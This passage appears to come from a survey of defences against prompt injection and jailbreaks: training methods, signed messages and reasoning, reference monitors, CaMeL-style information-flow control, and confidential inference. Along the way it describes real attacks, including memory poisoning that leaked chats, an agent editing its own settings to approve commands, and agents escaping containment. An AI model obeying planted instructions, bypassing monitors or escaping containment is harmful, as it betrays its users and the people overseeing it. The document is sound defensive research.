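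SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each training example, an attacking model proposes eight wordings in each of 30 rounds, and the team keeps the best of the 240. The team generated these attacks against a small Llama model and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against three versions of the Qwen model.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
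|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Agent tasks, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Text tasks, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Text tasks, 10 attempts by a specially trained attacker | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

The model remained about as good at ordinary tasks. The 8.8% represents seven successful attacks in only 80 test cases. SecPO also did fairly well when the planted instruction was close to the user's task. In one case, a user wanted a diagnosis and the planted instruction was to give a plausible but wrong one. The SecPO model gave the correct diagnosis, while the Meta-SecAlign model gave a wrong one. Across 481 cases of this kind, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign.

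*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives the model feedback on each token instead of on the whole answer, which matters because models often follow both the user's instruction and the planted one. In one test, the user asked about biodiversity, and the planted text contained an instruction to write a sentence about winter. The Meta-SecAlign model explained biodiversity well and then added the sentence about winter.

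In SecOPD, the model in training answers an input that contains a planted instruction, and a copy of the original model scores each token of that answer given the same input without the instruction. If the answer explains biodiversity but also includes a planted sentence about winter, the explanation scores well and the sentence about winter scores badly, because the copy gives it a low probability. A specially trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign.

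SecOPD teaches the model to reason as if the planted instruction were absent. Peng and colleagues warn that this could make attacks harder to detect by monitoring the model's reasoning.

### Marking every token

Special tokens mark only where a message begins and ends, so in the middle of a long email the model must infer from context that the text is still data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead marks every token as either instruction or data.

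A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. For tokens in the data, ASIDE rotates these numbers in pairs by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "delete" in an email then has a different embedding from "delete" in the developer's instructions. The application sets which text counts as data, and nothing in that text can undo the rotation. ASIDE then fine-tunes the model on ordinary examples, without any attacks, so that it learns to use the two kinds of embedding.

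Zverev and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They measured how well each model followed an unrelated instruction when it appeared in the instruction part of the input and ignored the same instruction when it appeared in the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with ordinary models whose input marked the boundary between the two parts. The average success rate of one set of attacks planted in text fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but in a test based on StruQ it fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%.

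The rotation itself seems to cause at least part of the gain. When the researchers used unrotated embeddings for planted instructions, the model followed them almost twice as often.

ASIDE helped less when the user was the attacker. In four tests of direct attacks on the system's instructions, the attacks' success rate fell by about nine points in two, by 2.7 points in a third, and not at all in the fourth. The experiments covered only single exchanges, whereas an agent may process many rounds of instructions and tool results.

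An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to each embedding instead of rotating it. Zverev and colleagues found that the distinction between instructions and data became less clear in the model's later layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes adding the signal again at intermediate layers.

### Proving where a message came from

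All of these methods rely on software giving each message the right role. This is harder when a message has been outside the server's control, such as when a customer's computer stored it between requests. A server can check such a message with a keyed hash.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different string. HMAC, a standard way of combining a hash function with a secret key, gives

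tag = HMAC(key, message).

HMAC computes a message's tag by applying a hash function H twice, as H(k₁ ‖ H(k₂ ‖ message)), where k₁ and k₂ come from the key and ‖ means joining two strings. The server sends out the message with its tag. When both come back, the server computes the tag again and compares it with the one it received. If they match, somebody with the key must have made the tag, and nobody has changed the message since. An attacker without the key would have to guess the tag, and the chance of guessing a 256-bit tag is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

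An attacker can copy a message with its tag and reuse both later or elsewhere, and the tag will still be valid. The server should therefore include the account, role, conversation and an expiry time in the text it tags.

A company could protect its system prompt by tagging the approved version with a secret key. The application would refuse to run if the tag did not match the stored prompt. This would detect edits by an intruder who did not have the key.

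Tags could also help with false claims of permission, such as one attacker's note telling a coding assistant that every target was "pre-approved". After checking that a customer owns a website, a provider could issue a tagged statement that the customer's account may test that site until a certain date. The provider's software would verify the tag and put the statement in the system message. The customer's own claims would stay in the user message, where the model could give them less weight.

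As with role names, it is safer to check tags in ordinary code than to ask the model to check them, because a program compares two tags exactly and never has to show the model the key. In the StruQ paper, Chen and colleagues discuss a proposal to replace command words such as "delete" with encoded versions and tell the model to obey only those. They say its effectiveness is unclear because the proposal did not include a full defence that works with arbitrary prompts.

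### Signed reasoning and prefilled answers

With many interfaces, the developer sends the whole conversation back with every request, including the model's earlier replies. A dishonest caller can edit those replies so that the model appears to have already agreed to something. The model may then continue as if it had.

Providers protect the model's reasoning, the working it writes before an answer, more strictly. Anthropic returns it to developers in "thinking blocks", which they send back with the next request. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the full reasoning is encrypted inside a signature field, which the interface uses to verify that Claude wrote the block. McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that he searched his own logs for the reasoning and found only a signature of about 600 characters. OpenAI can also return encrypted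 reasoning, which lets developers continue a conversation without OpenAI storing it.

If a signature covered only the reasoning, a caller could move a genuine block into a different conversation. A server can prevent this by including everything that came before in the tag:

tag = HMAC(key, earlier conversation ‖ reasoning).

Anthropic now runs a check with this effect. According to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the interface checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message has changed since Claude produced the block. If something has changed, accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 get an error by default, while older accounts get one only if they ask for it.

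Developers can also have the affected blocks dropped. Anthropic says the request then goes through, but the model does not see those blocks. The check therefore stops callers from reusing genuine reasoning in an altered conversation, but not from altering the visible messages.

Some interfaces have also let the caller write the beginning of the model's next answer, which is known as prefilling. It works because the model continues an unfinished assistant message in the chat template. Developers used it to control the answer's format, for example by starting with the opening bracket of a data file.

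A jailbreaker can use the same feature to start the answer with words of agreement, which can work because a refusal is unlikely to follow them. Prefilling is another kind of forged authority because it puts the caller's words in the role reserved for the model.

Anthropic's interface already rejected prefilled answers, in which the developer writes the model's first words, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to a *Model Migration Guide* for developers. The restriction also applies to Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *migration guide* for that model recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead. Developers can still ask for a particular format there. The restriction can't protect open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can write the whole token sequence.

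### Countermind

*Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes that every request to a model arrive in an encrypted wrapper tied to the time it was sent. A gateway would separate the request's origin, metadata and content, and check them before passing anything on. Other parts of the design would restrict which internal concepts the model could use for a given request and adapt the defences after an attack.

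Schwarz published the design with a plan to measure successful attacks, wrongly blocked requests and delays, but without results, so it is too early to say whether the design works or how much it would slow a model down.

The design assumes that attackers cannot get the secrets and that every request passes through the gateway. Even if both hold, an approved app would presumably wrap whatever its user typed, including a jailbreak. The wrapper therefore seems more useful for blocking requests that bypass the app than for screening those that come through it.

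### When the attacker is an authorised user

A valid signature proves where an instruction came from, but obeying that source is still a learned behaviour, and determined attackers have repeatedly overcome such behaviour. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always be able to evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. SecPO's results make such attacks look much harder than they did a year earlier, but a few still succeeded. This is a reason to enforce limits outside the model as well, as the next section explains.

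Most jailbreakers are authorised to give instructions, so if they signed a jailbreak, the signature would be valid. The papers on Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD and SecPO all assume an honest user and explicitly exclude jailbreaks. Separating sources helps against a jailbreak mainly when the user forges something, such as a system message, an approval or an earlier reply from the model.

Resellers such as Kriminal have more authority than an ordinary user because they are the application's developer. Kriminal can put its jailbreak prompt in the developer's role, which the hierarchy ranks above anything a user writes. Only the provider's own rules rank higher, and the model has to detect that the prompt conflicts with them.

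## How far can system design limit what a jailbroken model does?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model inside an agent as an untrusted component and having other software check its requests, as an operating system does with a program. The paper argues that training models to resist attacks is still useful, because it leaves less for the other defences to stop, but that security must not depend on it.

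Under this approach, the model can only propose an action, such as opening a file, running a command or sending data. A reference monitor compares the proposal with a policy before the action is carried out. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the model reads can make it more permissive. The monitor blocks a forbidden action whether the cause is a jailbreak, a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake. The model may also attack the monitor, so the monitor has to withstand hostile requests.

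*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof that the model cannot reliably decide on its own which instructions to follow. Suppose an agent reads a document that asks for a payment, and the same words could have come from the finance director or from a stranger. A fixed rule that uses only the text and the user's request must make the same decision in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The decision depends on who wrote the document, which the surrounding system can record. A developer could add the author's name to the prompt, but the model might still ignore it.

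Telling a model to be careful seems to work badly. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, but they still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model accepted "please execute this" as approval. Even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable, the models gave the same decision in every run for only 49–71% of cases.

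### Eleven attacks on real agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products and lists which of five security principles each violated.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: data moves only where the policy allows | 11 | ChatGPT's Mac app sent users' conversations to an attacker's server |
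| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Devin could open any network port, and published its whole file system |
| Complete mediation: every request passes the check | 3 | Command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without removing control codes |
| Tamper resistance: the agent cannot alter the trusted parts | 2 | The coding agent Amp edited its own settings to approve new commands |
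| Allowance for human error | 2 | A web page got an agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal, a trick first used on people |

The counts are approximate because the paper's descriptions of two attacks list violations that its summary leaves out. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and most of those make an agent leak data. Information flow might be less prominent in a broader sample.

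The ChatGPT attack shows why permissions alone are often not enough. A malicious website got the app to save the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the app loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server and included the user's text in the image's address. An assistant may have good reasons to remember preferences and load images, but here the harm came from letting a website write to the memory and letting private text be sent out in an image request.

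### Would better models or stronger agents make this pointless?

The paper considers the objection that robust models are enough, especially since outside controls cost money and can make an agent less useful. It argues in response that natural language is too ambiguous to settle what a user has authorised, and that small changes in the input can still change what a model does. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but attackers have found inputs that defeat both. The recent training methods described in the previous section make the objection stronger than it was in 2025, but they still let some attacks through, and a persistent attacker may need only one to succeed.

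Another objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of whatever contains it. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face through a shared download service. The paper attributes such failures to incomplete implementation. For instance, if isolated agents can all write to one service, they can use it to exchange messages, so the monitor has to cover that service too.

This reply is only partly reassuring, because the path that the designers forgot can always be named after an escape. The paper accepts that finding it beforehand is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. Its better argument is that explicit rules can improve steadily. If the monitor works, engineers can remove a permission without weakening any earlier restriction. Retraining a model does not guarantee this, as OpenAI found when resistance to jailbreaks fell during the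 development of GPT-6.2.

### Permissions that fit one task

A phone app does roughly the same things every day, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but the permissions an agent needs change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission to open that page and write in its comment box, but no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session.

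The user may then ask for a summary of the issue, which requires reading but not writing. If issue 745 depends on another issue, the agent may need to open that one too. By this point it has read text that outsiders could have written, so letting it choose its own new permissions would be risky. Erasing what it has read and starting again would be safe, but the agent would lose useful context.

The rules also have to apply at a level where different actions can be told apart. A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, and it is hard to write a rule about clicks that separates posting a comment from deleting a project. A system called ceLLMate therefore checks the web requests that the clicks produce.

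A sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, can enforce a model's permissions. But it usually cannot distinguish legitimate uses of a permitted action from harmful ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, a planted instruction can still get the agent to send secrets in a plausible message.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six patterns based on the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so the patterns deliberately restrict what an agent can do.

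| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Very little through outside data |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model instance reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
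| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the untrusted data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Influence the query |

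Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, instructions hidden in a malicious file can get that file counted as an invoice, but they cannot make the agent send other files to the attacker.

This protection depends on how restricted the answers are. For a programming agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting untrusted documentation into a strict format, such as one that limits function names to 30 characters. In a commentary with the same title as their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) wonders whether a creative attacker could fit a harmful instruction into a function name.

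### How CaMeL works

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as $VAR1, which the privileged model can use in its plan without reading the contents.

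Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, found a gap in this pattern and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap with an example from their paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model, which has read only the user's request, might write this program:

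```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker can edit the notes and gives their own address as Bob's. An ordinary agent might follow any instruction in the notes, including one to delete files. The dual-model pattern prevents this because the notes cannot add a step to the program. But the quarantined model may still return the attacker's address, and the program would then send the document there.

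CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, the software that carries out the program's steps. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. If a step computes y from the values x₁ to xₙ, then in simplified form

sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ).

The address therefore keeps the meeting notes as one of its sources, even though it looks like any other address. The document's permitted readers might be the user and Bob. Rewriting a text does not remove its labels either. In *SPA* (2026), which uses similar rules, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

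Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions. Here, the policy might allow the email only if the user already trusts the recipient's address or the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. The attacker's address fails both tests, so the interpreter stops and can ask the user. The same would happen with Bob's real address if it failed both tests, because the label shows where the address came from but not whether it is correct.

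The attacker could change the document's title instead, so that the program fetches a salary list. The policy would stop this if Bob were not allowed to read the list; otherwise, he would receive the wrong document.

Willison adds that the quarantined model does an easier task and can be smaller, so it could run on the user's computer. The company providing the privileged model would then never receive the contents of the notes.

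### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, the agent benchmark used in the previous section, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on a typical AgentDojo task, CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

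Other teams got much lower scores for CaMeL. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two newer models. CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of the tasks with its policy checks off, but only 37.5% with the checks on. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

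Both papers propose rival systems, and 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Differences in models, policies and software may also explain part of the gap. Even so, the problem does not seem specific to CaMeL. Garby and colleagues report that the system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7. Some of these tasks require data flows that a strict policy forbids. The 77% figure therefore looks achievable only with policies that fit the tasks well.

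Much of the security in these tests comes from planning the actions before reading untrusted data. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking tasks and attacks, the attack needs an action that the program for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the program in advance is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attacker could also use the planned actions. *Language-Based Agent Control* similarly found that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in the workplace-chat tests even without policy checks.

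AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance, so these results may understate the policies' benefits relative to their drawbacks. An attacker who could guess the program would try to change a value inside it, like Bob's address, and the policies are meant to stop that.

Fixing the program in advance can also fail unexpectedly. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that took each instruction from the file and ran the matching tool. With the policies off, this let whoever wrote the file control the agent.

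Garby and colleagues also question how far CaMeL's security is provable, since it has no formal proof of soundness and its tracking has gaps. If a program changes a variable because of a condition that depends on a secret, CaMeL labels the variable secret. But if the condition makes the program skip the change, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. CaMeL also doesn't track the software that retries failed programs, and repeated retries could leak a secret one bit at a time. Exploiting either gap requires a suitably written program, so the gaps matter most if the privileged model is misbehaving.

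Their own agent, Randori, runs in an interpreter whose security properties they proved in the proof-checking language Lean. With its checks always on, it completed 65–75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

Randori can do such tasks because its programs can explicitly declare an untrusted value trustworthy, which is called endorsement. When the team removed this ability, the attack failed, but some legitimate tasks failed too. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5%.

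### When agents call other agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent reads a database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

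The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it messaged Julie and also sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The separate channels lowered the average only slightly because few of the benchmark's attacks got through individual CaMeL agents, but a designer who relied on the 0.2% figure would have missed an attack that works.

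### Two systems that check every action

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses mandatory access control, in which every program is subject to central rules that no program can change. Its system, SEAgent, labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trusted or private. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of which agents and tools have passed information to one another.

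Before each tool call, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive change if unfiltered outside information comes earlier on the path. Suppose a text message contains an instruction to uninstall an app, and the agent that reads messages passes it to the agent that manages settings. SEAgent can trace the path from the message to the uninstall command and block the command without judging the message's wording.

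None of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against SEAgent, compared with 39% against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where it did about as well as the unprotected agent in most categories. It raised two false alarms, both when an agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. In a version that kept a memory of the conversation, accuracy on tasks with two tools fell from 74% to 50%.

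Ji and colleagues don't report how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks SEAgent can complete. Its rule against outside information leading to sensitive changes might also block legitimate requests, such as paying a bill that arrived by email. Despite its perfect security score, SEAgent may therefore complete fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended agent, as CaMeL does.

Jing's design applies separation of duties, the accounting rule that nobody should approve their own payment. A planner drafts an action, a gate with fixed rules approves or rejects it, an executor runs it and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval works only once and covers the exact contents of the file to be run, so the agent cannot get a harmless script approved and then swap in a harmful one.

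Jing's test comes closest to the situation of a fully jailbroken model, because it assumes the agent itself is the attacker. On 313 cases that Jing wrote, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with no controls and 7.7% of the time with all of them. The final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from a sandbox in the operating system. The system also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

These figures come from one researcher's own benchmark and partly from a simulation of the sandbox. Running 66 of the attacks in the real sandbox gave a similar total, 7.6%, but the results for individual attacks often differed. Jing also found four faults in the implementation, all by testing it rather than by reviewing the design. An early version checked only the description of an approved action, so the agent could still swap the file.

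### Who writes the rules?

All these systems need someone to write the policies and label the tools. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels and people correct them. Other systems use a model to translate ordinary-language requests into formal rules. The monitor then enforces those rules exactly, including any mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists reliable translation as an open research problem.

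Leaving the rules to users is not promising either, because even Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system for cloud services.

Labels also cause problems because they spread. A language model's output can depend on anything in its prompt, so a cautious system has to give that output the labels of every input. After an agent has read one web page and one confidential file, everything it writes counts as both untrusted and secret, and the policy may forbid nearly every further step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the dual-model pattern keeps untrusted data from tainting the planning model in this way.

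*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. It removed more unnecessary labels than any of the seven methods it was compared with, the best of which removed 38.3%. In its tests, dropping these labels did not let any attack get past a policy. But the estimates can be wrong, which brings back some of the uncertainty that labels were supposed to remove. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes the simpler remedy of giving sensitive tools to separate agents so that fewer labels mix.

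### Approval fatigue

When a policy blocks a useful action, the system can ask the user for permission. This works if the questions are rare. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that user fatigue is a problem for CaMeL.

People also turn off approval prompts. One of the eleven attacks used a support ticket to make the code editor Cursor leak passwords and other secrets. It worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the tool that read tickets, or had let the agent run without confirmation. SEAgent lets users always allow a particular pattern, which spares them repeated prompts but means one careless click can create a permanent exception.

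Better planning can reduce how often an agent needs human help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes an agent that considers the policy when choosing its next step and, where possible, avoids reading untrusted data before a sensitive action. The paper reports that the agent then needs less human help and completes just as many tasks. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that tries to recover when a policy blocks it. The system completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

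### Wrong data in the right place

A system can follow a correct plan, use only permitted tools, and still cause harm if its data is false. Ji and colleagues show this with CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asks the assistant to give his daughter access to the front door and says that her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access, but an attacker has added a different ID to the message, so it gives the attacker access instead.

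A stricter policy could require the ID to come from a list of family members. The owner would first have to add his daughter to the list, which is the job he wanted the assistant to do. APPA has the same difficulty when it limits an untrusted agent to a fixed set of answers, because a malicious agent can still pick a false one.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that checks each part of a tool call separately. The agent may take the name of a failed file from an error log, but it may not use the log to decide which tool to run or to mark a change as approved. The system safely completed 231 of 400 programming tasks, and Santos-Grueiro observed no case of untrusted text gaining authority it should not have had. The log could still contain the wrong file name, and the agent could still write a bad repair.

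### When the user is the jailbreaker

CaMeL and most of the other designs trust the user's request, because they are meant to stop prompt injection. A user who jailbreaks CaMeL's privileged model can get it to write a harmful program. Only the tools' permissions and policies can then limit the damage.

These limits can work well if the user has fewer rights than the agent. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose allowing an action a only if every person u who influenced it has permission for it:

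P(u, a) holds for every u in DC(a),

where DC(a) is the set of people whose words or documents contributed to the action. A house guest could then jailbreak the home assistant and still be unable to open the front door, because the guest has no permission to open it. The rule works only if the system records every influence correctly. It can also block useful work. If an employee asks an agent to update a customer's record from a colleague's report, both of them need permission to change the record.

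The rule gives no protection when the attacker controls the whole system. Cisco Talos studied logs from attackers who ran coding agents on computers they controlled. These attackers could choose the permissions themselves, so a policy on those computers would not have protected the companies they were attacking.

None of these designs stops a model from giving harmful text to the user who asked for it, since the monitor has no action to block. Labels don't help either, because they record only where data came from and who may read it. An explanation the model produces from its training contains none of the user's secrets and no text from a stranger, so CaMeL would not withhold it.

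## What does encryption protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Encryption stops outsiders from reading prompts or copying weights, but it doesn't stop jailbreaks. A language model works on readable text, so the system must decrypt each message before the model can process it. A jailbreak sent over an encrypted connection therefore reaches the model exactly as the user typed it.

Encryption makes it harder for a thief to intercept a login, read another customer's conversations or move the model's weights to a computer without safeguards. But it can make jailbreakers harder to catch, because a provider cannot review conversations for repeated attempts if it cannot read or keep them.

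### In storage, in transit and in use

An encryption algorithm E uses a key k to turn a message m into a ciphertext c, which looks like random data to anyone without the key. Decryption, D, reverses this:

c = E(k, m) and m = D(k, c).

OpenAI encrypts stored data with the AES-256 algorithm and data in transit with the TLS protocol, according to its *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*. AES-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many to try, so an attacker will usually do better to steal the key or find a place where the data is already decrypted.

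With TLS, the protocol browsers use for secure websites, the user's computer and the server agree on a fresh key when they connect, so someone listening in on a café's wifi gets only ciphertext. TLS protects the request only until that connection ends, which may be before the request reaches the model. For example, OpenAI has another company, Cloudflare, decrypt requests to its US and European addresses within the chosen region.

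One way to protect the key to stored data is to encrypt the key too. With OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management, OpenAI encrypts a customer's content with a data key, and the customer's own key system encrypts that data key with a master key that OpenAI never holds. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key next to the content and has the customer's system decrypt the key whenever OpenAI needs the content.

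A customer can cut off access to stored content by withdrawing OpenAI's permission to use the master key. Until then, OpenAI's systems can decrypt the content, so the encryption doesn't hide it from OpenAI.

Data in use is the hardest to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that running a model means doing arithmetic, mostly matrix multiplication, on the actual values of the prompt and the weights. Good encryption makes similar sentences look unrelated, and a model can do little without those similarities.

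Confidential computing works around this by decrypting data only inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot read. The hardware stops the operating system from accessing the area's memory and turns off debugging tools that could reveal what a program is doing. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running there.

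### A protected deployment, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design for a developer that wants to run its model on rented servers without trusting the cloud company that owns them. It works roughly as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key server controls the data key.
2. The rented server starts a small loading program inside the protected area. The program creates a public key, which others can use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key for decrypting them, which stays inside.
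3. The hardware measures the software and signs an attestation containing the measurement and the public key.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved software. If both are correct, it encrypts the data key with the program's public key and sends it over.
5. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads the model.
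6. The user's device checks an attestation as well, then encrypts the prompt so that only the loading program can decrypt it.
7. The model computes an answer from the readable prompt, and the program encrypts the answer before it leaves the protected area.

The measurement in step 3 is a chain of hashes. As the server starts up, a security chip combines the hash so far with each new piece of software:

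mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ componentᵢ).

The final value depends on every component and their order, so a server with even one altered file will produce a different measurement, and the key server will not release the key. The attestation has to include the public key because otherwise a dishonest operator could pass on a genuine attestation with its own public key and decrypt whatever came back.

Language models also need accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 has its own protected mode, so data can stay encrypted on the way from the processor to the accelerator. Data sent to chips without such a mode has to travel unencrypted, and other measures have to keep intruders away from it.

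An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. Everyone who relies on the loading program needs to be able to inspect its source code and check that the running version was built from it. If the build process is exactly repeatable, they can check the build by compiling the code themselves and comparing the results. The developer also has to remove versions with known security flaws from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker can start one of those versions, get the key and exploit the flaw.

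The key server may be easier to attack than the encryption. If a developer uses the cloud company's own key service, which many developers would find convenient, an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the service's policy and grant themselves permission to decrypt the weights. A key server inside the protected area avoids this risk but is harder to build. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

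### Apple, Anthropic and other designs

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promises that its servers use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards, and that even its own engineers cannot access the data while fixing a fault. It publishes the server software in a public log so that outside researchers can inspect it. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it harder for an attacker to target one person's requests.

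Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted with similar aims. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere and the cloud provider among the parties that a customer does not have to trust. The customer still has to trust the open-source build process and some low-level firmware that is not open source. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, an attestation service run by Intel checks the evidence before the customer sends any data.

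Other teams can now build such systems from available parts. In 2025, Stanford researchers found no ready-made code for an encrypted chat between a laptop and a protected H100, so they had to write their own (Hazy Research, *Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025). Since then, Google Cloud has released a toolkit for encrypting prompts to an attested server, and *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that runs on Intel processors and Nvidia H100s.

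Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which presents early research, puts more weight on protecting the model. It describes a small loader, the only component that can decrypt data for the accelerator. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to have reviewed the code. The rest of the server handles only encrypted data, so it can change often without affecting security. This keeps the trusted computing base small, at least around the accelerator. A separate server still decrypts each request to turn it into tokens, so it needs equal protection.

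Anthropic also suggests that the loader could run the model only if a safety classifier has signed the request. This comes closer than the other designs to a defence against jailbreaks. An intruder inside Anthropic's network who sent prompts straight to the model would lack the signature, so the classifier would be much harder to bypass. But a jailbreak that the classifier failed to detect would still get a valid signature.

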